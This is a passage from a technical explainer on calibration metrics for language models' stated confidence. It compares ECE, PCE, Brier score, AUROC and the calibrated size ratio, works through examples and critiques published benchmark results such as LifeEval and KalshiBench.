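For a language model's confidence in its own answer, the event is that the answer is right, so a confidence of 0.35 counts as a prediction that the answer is wrong. In the 100-answer example, PCE treats the ten answers at 0.35 as underconfident. Under the definition for events, the model was too sure that they were wrong, so their contribution of 0.015 moves to the overconfident term. Assuming the gap is the same throughout each bin, the overconfident term rises from 0.125 to 0.140 and the underconfident term falls from 0.025 to 0.010.

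The reversal could be much larger on a hard benchmark. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.4 and gets 10% right, its PCE is 0.30. Berta and colleagues' definition counts the whole 0.30 as underconfidence, because the answers were wrong more often than the model's confidence implied. This problem arises with four options or free-text answers, but not with a two-label classifier, whose confidence in its chosen label is never below 0.5.

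Confidences of exactly 0.5 cause another difficulty, because they favor neither side. Berta and colleagues assume that such predictions do not occur. Language models often state round numbers, so an evaluator cannot rely on that assumption.

Both problems disappear if the evaluator treats "the answer is right" as the favored side at every confidence. This is valid because the theory behind V-ECE covers any one-sided gap of this kind. The evaluator follows the usual V-ECE procedure, but records confidence minus verdict for each held-out answer that the fitted model marks as overconfident, and 0 for every other answer. The average of these numbers estimates PCE.

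If the held-out answers match the 100-answer example and the fitted model gets every direction right, the estimate is 0.125. If the fitted model wrongly marks the ten answers at 0.35 as overconfident, they contribute −0.015 and the estimate falls to 0.110. Such mistakes can only lower the expected score, as with V-ECE.

### The case for counting one direction

Counting only overconfidence makes sense when overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence. This can happen when users check only the answers given with low confidence. Ma and colleagues point to healthcare, law and finance, where high confidence in a wrong answer can lead users to make bad decisions.

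An experiment by Steyvers and colleagues shows how ECE can obscure this difference. They asked 42 people to estimate the probability that GPT-4o mini's answers to trivia questions were right. Each person rated 40 answers and saw the model's explanation for each one, but not its confidence.

| Whose confidence in the answers | ECE | Overconfidence error |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.141 | 0.008 |
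| People who read its usual explanations | 0.165 | 0.084 |
| People who read explanations matched to its confidence | 0.111 | 0.008 |

The people in the second row had only a slightly higher ECE than the model, but their overconfidence error was about ten times as high. They trusted many answers that turned out to be wrong, while the model's calibration errors were almost all underconfidence, which is safer.

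For the third row, the researchers had the model begin its explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's confidence. Overconfidence error fell by nine-tenths but ECE fell by only a third, so someone who looked only at ECE would have missed most of the improvement. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between the phrases using the same ratings.

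A one-sided score ignores the harm that underconfidence can do. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at a confidence of 0.7 and gets 95 right. If checking an answer counts as a loss of 1 and an undetected error as a loss of 5, a user who trusts the model's confidence will check every answer with a confidence below 0.8, for a total loss of 100. Accepting every answer would have meant 5 errors, for a loss of only 25. The model's PCE is 0 even though its underconfidence added 75 to the user's loss.

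The loss is greater when the user cannot reliably check the answer and must either accept it or do without it. In all three of their experiments with modified explanations, Steyvers and colleagues found that participants rated an answer as less likely to be right when the model wrote that it was not sure. A model that expresses too much doubt could therefore lead people to reject right answers.

Users who know less than a model can do worse by rejecting its answers. In the experiments with multiple-choice questions, when participants replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Few of the participants were experts in the subjects, and the study did not establish that the model's expressed doubt caused the replacements.

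An evaluator who publishes PCE should also report the underconfident part, because how much each direction matters depends on what users do with the answers. A model with a PCE of 0.125 and an underconfident part of 0.025 is overconfident on balance by 10 percentage points, while a model with the same PCE and an underconfident part of 0.300 is underconfident on balance by 17.5 points. Training that rewards only a low PCE would favor both models equally, and it could reach a PCE of 0 by lowering every confidence.

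## Why a low score can mislead, and what to report with it

A low ECE or PCE does not guarantee that a model's confidence is useful. A model can score well by giving every answer the same confidence, and it can get a PCE of 0 by reporting zero confidence in every answer. Overconfidence on some questions can also cancel underconfidence on others.

### The same confidence for every answer

Suppose a model is right 70% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE and PCE are both 0, but its confidence does not indicate which answers are wrong, as with Model A in the opening section. *CALIBER* (2026), a paper on training models to state better confidences, warns against relying on ECE alone for this reason.

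Some real models come close to this. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that answers questions about images, on clean photographs of 100 foods and 18 degraded versions, such as blurred or darkened ones. The model's mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions. Its accuracy was usually close to that or somewhat higher, so ECE was mostly between 0.02 and 0.12. On the darkest images, accuracy fell to 0.22, but mean confidence was still 0.87 and ECE rose to 0.650. ECE was low in the other conditions because accuracy happened to be near the model's usual stated confidence.

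### A confidence of zero

A model that is right 70% of the time but always states a confidence of 0 has a PCE of 0, although its ECE is 0.70.

Smaller reductions in confidence can improve both scores. If the model in the 100-answer example lowered every confidence by 0.20, its PCE would fall from 0.125 to 0 and its ECE from 0.150 to 0.100. The model would then be underconfident by 10 percentage points on average instead of overconfident by 10, and its confidence would separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

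### Question sets that cancel out

Suppose a model answers two equally large sets of questions, always with a confidence of 0.8. It gets 60% right in one set and 100% in the other. Each set has an ECE of 0.20 when scored separately, but when the answers are pooled, accuracy is 80% and ECE is 0. PCE is 0.20 for the harder set and 0 for both the easier set and the pooled answers.

This is the same cancellation that occurs in wide bins, but narrower bins cannot reveal it because all the answers have the same confidence. If the pooled and separate ECEs use the same bins, the pooled ECE cannot exceed the average of the separate ECEs, weighted by the number of answers in each set.

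Li, Khandelwal and Guu (2024), in *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models*, found that a low ECE on combined subjects can hide higher ECEs on individual ones. They used MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 57 subjects. One model had an ECE of 0.02 on five subjects combined but a higher ECE on each subject alone, up to about 0.07 on virology. For LLaMA-65B, an older open model, ECE on all 57 subjects combined was lower than on most individual subjects.

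Part of this difference may be noise. Some MMLU subjects have only about 100 test questions, and with so few, even a calibrated model can have a measured ECE of about 0.07. Li and colleagues acknowledge that small samples make some of their curves jagged, but report that a second benchmark with more questions confirmed the finding.

Newer evidence comes from a much larger test. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, trained language models to choose among listed options and give each option a probability. They tested the models on 307,900 decisions in four domains. To correct overconfidence, they adjusted all of a model's probabilities with a single number, called a temperature, which they had fitted on separate data. These are the ECEs of their smallest model before and after the correction:

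| Decisions | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.011 | 0.003 |
| General | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| Medical | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Legal | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| Finance | 0.015 | 0.031 |

The pooled ECE fell by almost three-quarters, but the medical and financial ECEs rose. After the correction, the model was still overconfident by 1.4 percentage points on general decisions, but had become underconfident by 1.1 points on medical decisions and 2.0 points on financial ones. These errors canceled in the pooled bins, so the pooled ECE was lower than any single domain's.

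Even a single domain's ECE can hide poor calibration on a smaller set of questions. The largest decision-only model had a pooled ECE of about 0.01, but its ECE was 0.226 on 3,151 product-catalog questions. Those questions make up only about 1% of the benchmark, so they could have little effect on the pooled score.

Differences between groups also matter when users rely on a confidence threshold. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that likewise assigns probabilities to listed options. Brom used English requests to choose thresholds above which 95% of answers would be right. With the same thresholds, accuracy reached 95% in only 8 of 51 other locales (combinations of language and region).

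### Choosing the groups

An evaluator should define groups by something known before the model answers, such as the subject, language or source of the question. Splitting by the correct answer can make a calibrated model look badly miscalibrated. Suppose a moderation model labels every post harmful with a confidence of 0.8, and 80% of the posts are harmful. The model is calibrated overall, with an ECE of 0. But its ECE is 0.20 on the harmful posts, where it is always right, and 0.80 on the harmless ones, where it is always wrong.

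*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for content moderators, reports that Llama-3.1-8B had an ECE of 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. The difference shows that the model flagged too many harmless items, but it does not measure how far users can trust a flag, because users do not know in advance which items are harmless. The pooled ECE of 0.368 is better evidence that the model was miscalibrated.

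Each group also needs enough questions to keep the noise low. For small groups, the mean gap is the safest score. Michael and colleagues used the mean gap to show that models tended to be overconfident on law-school logic questions and when detecting made-up statements, but underconfident on a set of science questions and the English section of a college admission test.

### The Brier score

The formula for the Brier score is

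$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2,$$

where c<sub>i</sub> is the confidence of answer i and y<sub>i</sub> is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. A right answer at 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.81.

The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a model gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. To see why, suppose an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states a confidence c. The expected score is

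$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The model cannot change p(1 − p) by stating a different confidence, and (c − p)² is smallest when c = p.

A model can get a low ECE without distinguishing the questions it is likely to get right from those it is less likely to get right. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions and a 50% chance on each of 50 others. Its true calibration error is 0 if it states 0.9 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, but also if it states 0.7 for every question. In a test of these 100 questions, the constant confidence has the lower ECE on average, about 0.033 compared with 0.045, because accuracy in one bin of 100 answers is less noisy than in two bins of 50. The Brier score, for which lower is also better, favors the separate confidences, with an expected score of 0.17 compared with 0.21 for the constant one.

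PCE is further from being proper, since any confidence at or below the true probability gives a true PCE of 0.

The refinement part of the Brier score can be split further. If all the answers in a bin have the same confidence, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr)^2}_{\text{calibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\bigl(\text{acc}(B_m)-a\bigr)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + a(1-a),$$

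where a is the accuracy over all answers and the last two terms together are the refinement part. Resolution measures discrimination, since it is large when some bins have much higher accuracy than others. The last term is the score of a model that always states its overall accuracy.

In the 100-answer example, resolution is only 0.005, while the calibration part is 0.0255. Miscalibration therefore raises the Brier score by more than discrimination lowers it, and the model would have done better by stating 0.7 every time, for a score of 0.21 instead of 0.2305.

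In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found a case where ECE and the Brier score favored different methods. They compared recalibrated stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers, using Qwen2.5 models on the same 842 questions.

| Confidence | ECE | Calibration part | Resolution | Brier score |
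|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had half the ECE of agreement but also half the resolution, meaning it separated right answers from wrong ones less well. The models answered only 28% of the questions correctly, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, the recalibrated stated confidence never went above 0.5. Its ECE was low because it stayed close to the overall accuracy.

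A Brier score is hard to judge without a reference value. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used 0.1875, the expected score of someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence. Five of their 15 models scored worse. A more direct test of the confidences is whether they score better than a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.191, worse than the guesser. But with its accuracy of 0.673, a constant confidence would have scored 0.220, so its stated confidences were informative. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367, far worse than the 0.247 it would have scored with a constant confidence.

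The Brier score does not show the direction of miscalibration. At an accuracy of 0.7, an overconfident model that always states 0.9 and an underconfident model that always states 0.5 both score 0.25. The Brier score therefore cannot replace PCE or the mean gap as a measure of overconfidence.

### AUROC

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 when every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is chance level. An evaluator can compute it by comparing pairs of right and wrong answers, without plotting the curve.

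The 100-answer example has 70 right and 30 wrong answers, which form 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,200 of them, counting each tie as half a pair, so AUROC is 0.57, only slightly better than chance.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. The overconfident Model B in the opening section has an AUROC of 0.81. Correcting its two confidences to 0.90 and 0.30 lowers its Brier score from 0.305 to 0.15 but leaves its AUROC at 0.81. A model can therefore have a high AUROC and still be extremely overconfident.

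AUROC is also useful for comparing sources of confidence, because a recalibration that preserves the order of the answers cannot change it. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60 for stated confidence and 0.63 to 0.75 for confidence from token probabilities. Such a recalibration could lower the ECE of the stated confidence, but could not raise its AUROC.

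AUROC needs enough wrong answers as well as right ones, and it is undefined if a model makes no errors. On the clean photographs in Ferdous's test, AUROC was 0.49 for stated confidence and 0.92 for token probability. But accuracy was 99% on about 100 images, so both figures seem to depend on a single error. The results under the strongest glare are better evidence because they include about 13 errors, and AUROC there was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for token probability. On the darkest images, with about 78 errors, neither method worked well, and the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.62.

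Pooling can also inflate AUROC. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.9 on 100 easy questions and gets 90 right, and gives 0.5 on 100 hard questions and gets 50 right. AUROC is 0.5 within each set but 0.74 for the pooled answers, because the confidence shows which set a question comes from. Knowing the set may help someone who asks an equal mix of easy and hard questions, but not someone who asks only hard ones.

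### The three cases compared

The Brier score and AUROC give these results for the three models:

| Model | ECE | PCE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant at the model's accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.7, 70% right | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Always 0, 70% right | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.8, both sets pooled | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Always 0.8, set with 60% right | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
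| Always 0.8, set with 100% right | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | undefined |

An AUROC of 0.5 exposes the constant confidence in every row where it is defined. The Brier score also exposes the model that always states 0, because its score of 0.70 is much worse than 0.21. But neither measure, when computed on the pooled answers, shows that a model is overconfident on one set and underconfident on the other. An evaluator must score the sets separately to see that.

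### The calibrated size ratio

A single wrong answer barely affects ECE in a large test, even if the model was almost certain of it. Martin-Maroto and colleagues proposed the calibrated size ratio (CSR) to give such errors more weight:

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\ y_i=0}\frac{1}{1-c_i}.$$

The sum covers only the wrong answers. An error at a confidence of 0.5 adds 2, one at 0.95 adds 20 and one at 0.999 adds 1,000. A calibrated model has an expected CSR of 1, because only one in 20 of its answers at a confidence of 0.95 is wrong. Values above 1 suggest overconfidence. A CSR of 10 means a calibrated model would need a test about ten times as large to produce the observed errors.

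In the 100-answer example, CSR is 2.85. The paper also gives a formula for the standard deviation of CSR for a calibrated model:

$$\sigma_{\text{CSR}} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{c_i}{1-c_i}}.$$

In the example, the standard deviation is 0.31, so the measured CSR is 5.9 standard deviations above 1. The paper uses the normal distribution to convert this distance into a "risk probability". A value of 99% means that a calibrated model would produce a CSR this high only about 1% of the time, not that the model has a 99% chance of being overconfident.

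Martin-Maroto and colleagues tested CSR in 8,000 simulations that combined ten distributions of confidence with eight patterns of accuracy. CSR usually separated overconfident patterns from calibrated and underconfident ones. Its weakest result for an overconfident pattern came when most confidences were near 0 or 1. In that case, CSR was more than three standard deviations above 1 in only 30% of trials.

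CSR was also tested on 15 real datasets with XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. Before recalibration, two datasets had a CSR more than three standard deviations above 1. Ten did after isotonic regression, a common recalibration method that can assign confidences of exactly 0 or 1, and none did after Platt scaling, which fits a smooth curve. These results do not establish how well CSR works for language models.

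Language models often state a confidence of 100%, and one wrong answer at that confidence makes CSR infinite. An evaluator can cap the confidences, but the score then depends on the cap. In a test of 100 answers, one such error adds about 1 to CSR with a cap of 0.99 and about 100 with a cap of 0.9999.

CSR also lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel out. It is 1 for the model that always states 0.7 confidence, and 1 for the pooled sets at 0.8 confidence, although it is 2 for the harder set and 0 for the easier one. CSR is best used as an additional check for high-confidence errors, in tests where no confidence equals 1.

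### The shortest useful report

These items are enough to judge overconfidence on one set of questions. The values are for the 100-answer example, assuming each answer is to a different question. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Number of answers | 100 |
| Accuracy | 0.70 (0.61 to 0.79) |
| Mean confidence | 0.80 |
| Mean gap | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |
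| ECE | 0.150 (calibrated model: 0.056) |
| PCE | 0.125 (calibrated model: 0.028) |
| Underconfident part | 0.025 (calibrated model: 0.028) |
| AUROC | 0.57 (0.45 to 0.69) |
| Bins | Ten of equal width, lower boundary included |

For ECE, PCE and the underconfident part, the table gives the average score of a simulated calibrated model instead of a bootstrap interval.

The mean gap and PCE indicate that the model is overconfident, while the underconfident part is no larger than noise alone would produce. The interval for AUROC includes 0.5, so 100 answers are too few to tell whether the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones at all.

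AUROC is the best single measure of discrimination to report, because it needs no bins and does not depend on how high the confidences are. An evaluator who has room for one more number can add the Brier score, with a(1 − a) beside it.

If the test covers several subjects, languages or benchmarks, each needs its own row with at least the number of answers, the accuracy, the mean gap and its interval. In the example with two sets at 0.8, those rows would show gaps of +0.20 and −0.20, which cancel out in the pooled scores.

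## How the scores change with the difficulty of the benchmark

Language models usually look more overconfident on harder benchmarks. This is partly because a model's average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most its error rate, which is lower on easier benchmarks. The difference also depends on how much the model lowers its confidence when questions get harder, and on the subject, format and selection of the questions.

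### The ceiling on PCE

PCE can't exceed the error rate, so a model that gets 95% of a benchmark right has a PCE of at most 0.05, while one that gets 30% right can have a PCE as high as 0.70.

Ma and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on five sets of mathematics problems after GRPO training. These are the results with stated confidence:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Highest possible PCE | PCE | PCE as share of maximum | ECE |
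|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.880 | 0.120 | 0.104 | 87% | 0.105 |
| AMC 2023 | 0.720 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 93% | 0.277 |
| AMC 2024 | 0.589 | 0.411 | 0.350 | 85% | 0.370 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.510 | 85% | 0.515 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.283 | 0.717 | 0.593 | 83% | 0.593 |

PCE is almost six times as high on AIME 2025 as on MATH-500, but as a share of the maximum it is slightly lower. If the model is overconfident in every bin, this share equals

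$$\frac{\bar{c}-a}{1-a} = 1-\frac{1-\bar{c}}{1-a},$$

where c̄ is mean confidence and a is accuracy. The last fraction divides the errors that the model's confidence implies by the errors it made. On MATH-500, the confidence implies about 2 errors in 100 answers, and the model made 12. On AIME 2025, it implies about 12, and the model made 72. The model therefore expected only a small fraction of its errors on either benchmark. For someone who relies on the answers, the difference matters more than the ratio, because 100 AIME answers contain about 59 unexpected errors and 100 MATH-500 answers about 10.

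A model's PCE can be low even when its ceiling is high. Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with their own method, DCPO, which rewards the model separately for its answer and its stated confidence. That version also got 28.3% right on AIME 2025, but its ECE was 0.130 instead of 0.593.

Some of the PCE values in the same paper contradict its formula. The five above are possible, since none exceeds the ceiling or the ECE. The increase with difficulty doesn't depend on them, because PCE is at least ECE minus accuracy. On AIME 2025 it must therefore be at least 0.310, well above 0.120, the highest PCE possible on MATH-500.

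The code benchmarks show the same pattern. On HumanEval+, a set of short programming exercises, the GRPO model had an accuracy of 94.4% and an ECE of 0.083. On versions 5 and 6 of LiveCodeBench, which has harder programming problems, it had accuracies of 32.0% and 27.8% and ECEs of 0.393 and 0.386. The published PCE values do not help with this comparison. On HumanEval+, for example, PCE is 0.083, although the error rate is only 0.056.

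The order of benchmarks with similar accuracy is less certain. Each AIME has 30 problems, so the difference in accuracy between 2024 and 2025 has a standard error of up to about 0.12, which is as large as the difference. The contrast with MATH-500 is much too large to be due to chance.

### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists found a similar pattern in people, called the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Michael and colleagues credit the finding to a 1977 paper by Lichtenstein and Fischhoff. The ceiling alone can't produce this effect, because it limits overconfidence on easy questions but doesn't cause underconfidence.

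Michael and colleagues favor the explanation that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy. They cite Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) for the point that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. Accuracy falls more than confidence does when questions get harder, which increases overconfidence, and rises more when they get easier, which leads to underconfidence.

A straight line is enough to describe this. Suppose that a model's mean confidence on a set of questions with accuracy a is

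$$\bar{c} = m + b\,(a-m).$$

Here m is the accuracy at which the model is neither overconfident nor underconfident on balance, and b is the change in confidence for each unit of change in accuracy. The mean gap is then

$$\bar{c}-a = (1-b)(m-a).$$

If b is 1, the gap is 0 at every difficulty. If b is below 1, the model is overconfident on sets with accuracy below m and underconfident on sets with accuracy above m. For example, with m = 0.7 and b = 0.5, the gap is +0.20 at an accuracy of 0.3 and −0.10 at an accuracy of 0.9.

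A model can show the effect without being overconfident in general. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. Suppose also that the model correctly classifies 75% of the questions of each kind as easy or hard. It then answers 75% of the questions it classifies as easy correctly, and 45% of those it classifies as hard. If it gives those two percentages as its confidence, it is perfectly calibrated.

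| Questions in the test | Mean confidence | Accuracy | ECE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy and hard | 0.600 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy only | 0.675 | 0.90 | 0.225 | 0 |
| Hard only | 0.525 | 0.30 | 0.225 | 0.225 |

A benchmark of only the hard questions would show serious overconfidence. Training the model to lower its confidence until it passed that benchmark would make it underconfident on the full mixture of questions. A high PCE on a hard benchmark is therefore weak evidence about the model's calibration on ordinary questions.

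This account doesn't explain all overconfidence on hard tests. A model that always states a confidence of 95% is overconfident on any mix of questions where it gets less than 95% right. Michael and colleagues found a mean confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79% across their six question sets. They attribute part of the difference to the difficulty of the questions, but also suggest that models fail to detect some of the gaps in their knowledge.

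### LifeEval

Most comparisons of easy and hard benchmarks vary the subject and format along with the difficulty. Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary only the difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. For example, it might guess 78 for an American man who has lived to at least 25, and state a probability of 0.35 that this is within 5 years of the truth.

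The researchers don't need to know when any real person died. They calculate the probability that the guess falls within the margin from the life tables of the United States Social Security Administration, which give the chance of dying at each age. For a guess k, a margin r, a sex s and a starting age a, the probability is

$$p = \sum_{i=k-r}^{k+r} S_i(a,s)\,q_i(s), \qquad S_i(a,s)=\prod_{j=a}^{i-1}\bigl(1-q_j(s)\bigr).$$

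S<sub>i</sub> is the chance that someone who has reached age a lives to age i, and q<sub>i</sub> is the chance of dying at age i after reaching it. Using p as the verdict removes the noise that individual deaths would add to ECE.

The tables also give a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on human opinion or any model's results. A question's difficulty is 1 minus the probability that the best possible guess succeeds. The best possible average score is 56.8%.

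Eleven models from 2024 and 2025 were tested on up to 808 questions. At the hardest level, a margin of 1 year, their mean confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 percentage points. At the easiest level, a margin of 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by about 12 points. Between these levels, confidence rose by 46 points and the true probability by 82, so b, the ratio of the two changes, was about 0.56.

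The average covers very different models. The table uses each model's mean gap to split its ECE into PCE and the underconfident part. The last column is the slope from the researchers' regression of the gap on difficulty. It is 0 if the gap is the same at every difficulty, and about 1 if confidence doesn't change with difficulty.

| Model | Mean confidence | Mean score | ECE | PCE | Underconfident part | Slope |
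|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.531 | 0.545 | 0.040 | 0.013 | 0.027 | 0.180 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.498 | 0.540 | 0.063 | 0.011 | 0.052 | 0.327 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.572 | 0.544 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.053 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.534 | 0.538 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.092 |
| o3 | 0.541 | 0.542 | 0.029 | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.189 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0.798 | 0.530 | 0.267 | 0.267 | 0.000 | 0.996 |
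| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.637 | 0.533 | 0.124 | 0.114 | 0.010 | 0.782 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.636 | 0.538 | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.000 | 0.192 |
| GPT-4o | 0.598 | 0.545 | 0.085 | 0.069 | 0.016 | 0.604 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.720 | 0.535 | 0.185 | 0.185 | 0.000 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.599 | 0.484 | 0.142 | 0.128 | 0.014 | 0.941 |

Almost all of Claude Haiku 3's ECE of 0.267 is overconfidence, while five-sixths of Claude Sonnet 4's 0.063 is underconfidence. The two models' guesses were about equally good, so the difference comes from their stated confidence.

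Claude Haiku 3's result also shows how a pooled score can hide the hard-easy effect. Its slope of nearly 1 means that it stated about the same confidence whatever the margin. If its guesses were as good as the average at each margin, a constant confidence of 0.80 would be about 0.70 too high with a margin of 1 year and 0.12 too low with a margin of 20 years. But easy and hard questions share the same bins, so overconfidence on the hard ones offsets underconfidence on the easy ones, and the underconfident part of the score is 0.

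The first five models in the table are reasoning models. Their average slope was 0.168, compared with 0.732 for the six chat models. Some of them may have recalled the life tables from their training data. When Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 look for signs of this, it found strong evidence in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 50% of those from o3, but in only one of Claude Sonnet 3.7's 751 responses. Recall doesn't fully explain the low slopes, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 still had a slope of 0.177 and an ECE of 0.037 on the 692 questions where Claude Sonnet 4 found no sign of recall at all.

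Difficulty is unusually easy to notice in LifeEval because the question states the margin. By contrast, a trivia question about an obscure prize may look just like one about a famous prize. Another difference is that LifeEval's difficulty comes from chance, whereas most benchmarks are hard because they require knowledge or reasoning that models lack. The effect may therefore be larger or smaller on other benchmarks.

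### Recent results and the formulas behind them

Several other recent benchmarks report calibration on hard questions. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, which uses questions from Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses short factual questions in 11 languages about local cultures. The table compares their results with those from ConfidenceBench, the multiple-choice test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, and with Han and colleagues' figures for o3 on *Humanity's Last Exam*.

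| Benchmark | Models with a published error | Questions | Accuracy of these models | Calibration error | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KalshiBench | 5 | 300 | 64% to 69% | 0.120 to 0.395 | ECE for the probability of "yes" |
| ConfidenceBench | 15 | 200 | 55% to 83% | 0.067 to 0.344 | ECE for the chosen answer |
| MSQA | 5 of the 21 tested | 1,064 | 25% to 68% | 0.341 to 0.682 | ECE for the answer given |
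| *Humanity's Last Exam* | 1 (o3) | 2,500 | 20% | 0.34 | RMS calibration error |

The errors in the table aren't comparable without some corrections, the largest of which is for KalshiBench. Nel asked for a "yes" or "no" answer and for the probability that the answer is "yes". The ECE compares this probability with the share of events that happened. GPT-5.2, which had the highest ECE, answered "yes" to only 69 questions but gave a probability above 50% for 299 of the 300. It apparently gave its confidence in its own answer instead, so the calculation treated a confident "no" as a confident "yes".

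In GPT-5.2's highest bin, the mean probability was 95.9% and the published accuracy was 33.7%, which is the share of events that happened, not the share of answers that were right. Elsewhere, Nel reports that 27.7% of the model's answers above 90% confidence were wrong, so about 72% were right. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2 also gave high probabilities of "yes" far more often than they answered "yes". Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest ECE, hardly did this.

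The mean gap is a safer measure here. Nel's mean confidence appears to count a 20% probability of "yes" as 80% confidence in "no", so it works whichever way a model understood the prompt. These are the resulting gaps:

| Model | Published ECE | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.120 | 0.738 | 0.693 | 0.045 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.284 | 0.737 | 0.643 | 0.094 |
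| Kimi-K2 | 0.298 | 0.794 | 0.671 | 0.123 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.395 | 0.801 | 0.653 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.297 | 0.817 | 0.657 | 0.160 |

With 300 questions, the standard error of accuracy is about 0.027. Four of the models were clearly overconfident, while Claude Opus 4.5's gap could be due to chance. Nel also concludes, mainly from GPT-5.2's ECE of 0.395, that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. The corrected gaps give little support for this, since GPT-5.2 is no longer the worst.

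MSQA has the highest ECEs in the table: 0.341 for GPT-5.2, 0.391 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.568 for Doubao-2.0-lite, 0.589 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.682 for Qwen3-Next. Adding ECE to accuracy gives a quick check on these values, because for a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, the sum is its mean confidence, which can't exceed 1. The sum is 0.98 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is possible if the model was nearly always certain.

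For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the sum is 1.07. If its accuracy were the 67.9% in the main results, at least 0.07 of its ECE would have to come from underconfidence. But Chen and colleagues report overconfidence, with most models between 20% and 50% accurate even when their confidence is above 90%. They may have measured calibration on different questions or under different conditions. In a separate experiment on web search, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 18.5%, compared with 39.0% in the main results. The evidence for severe overconfidence on MSQA is strong, but the exact ECEs shouldn't be paired with the main accuracies.

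*Humanity's Last Exam* uses RMS calibration error, so the mean gap between confidence and accuracy is easier to compare across benchmarks. In Han and colleagues' tests, o3 was overconfident by about 35 percentage points on that benchmark and underconfident by about 13 on GSM8k. Its accuracy was 76 points lower on the harder test, but its confidence was only 29 points lower. The top model on the public leaderboard has an RMS error of 39%, so its PCE is at most 0.39. The mean gap for o1 is 0.85, so its PCE is at least 0.85.

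Overconfidence also appears on tasks that require little factual knowledge. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tested 24 models on abstract logic. They measured calibration on a task in which models fill in missing steps in a chain of equations. They report that miscalibration was widespread and overconfidence was especially marked, and they warn against using a threshold on stated confidence to decide which answers to accept.

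### Subject and question format

Difficulty alone doesn't determine the gap. The averages for the 11 models on the six question sets used by Michael and colleagues are as follows:

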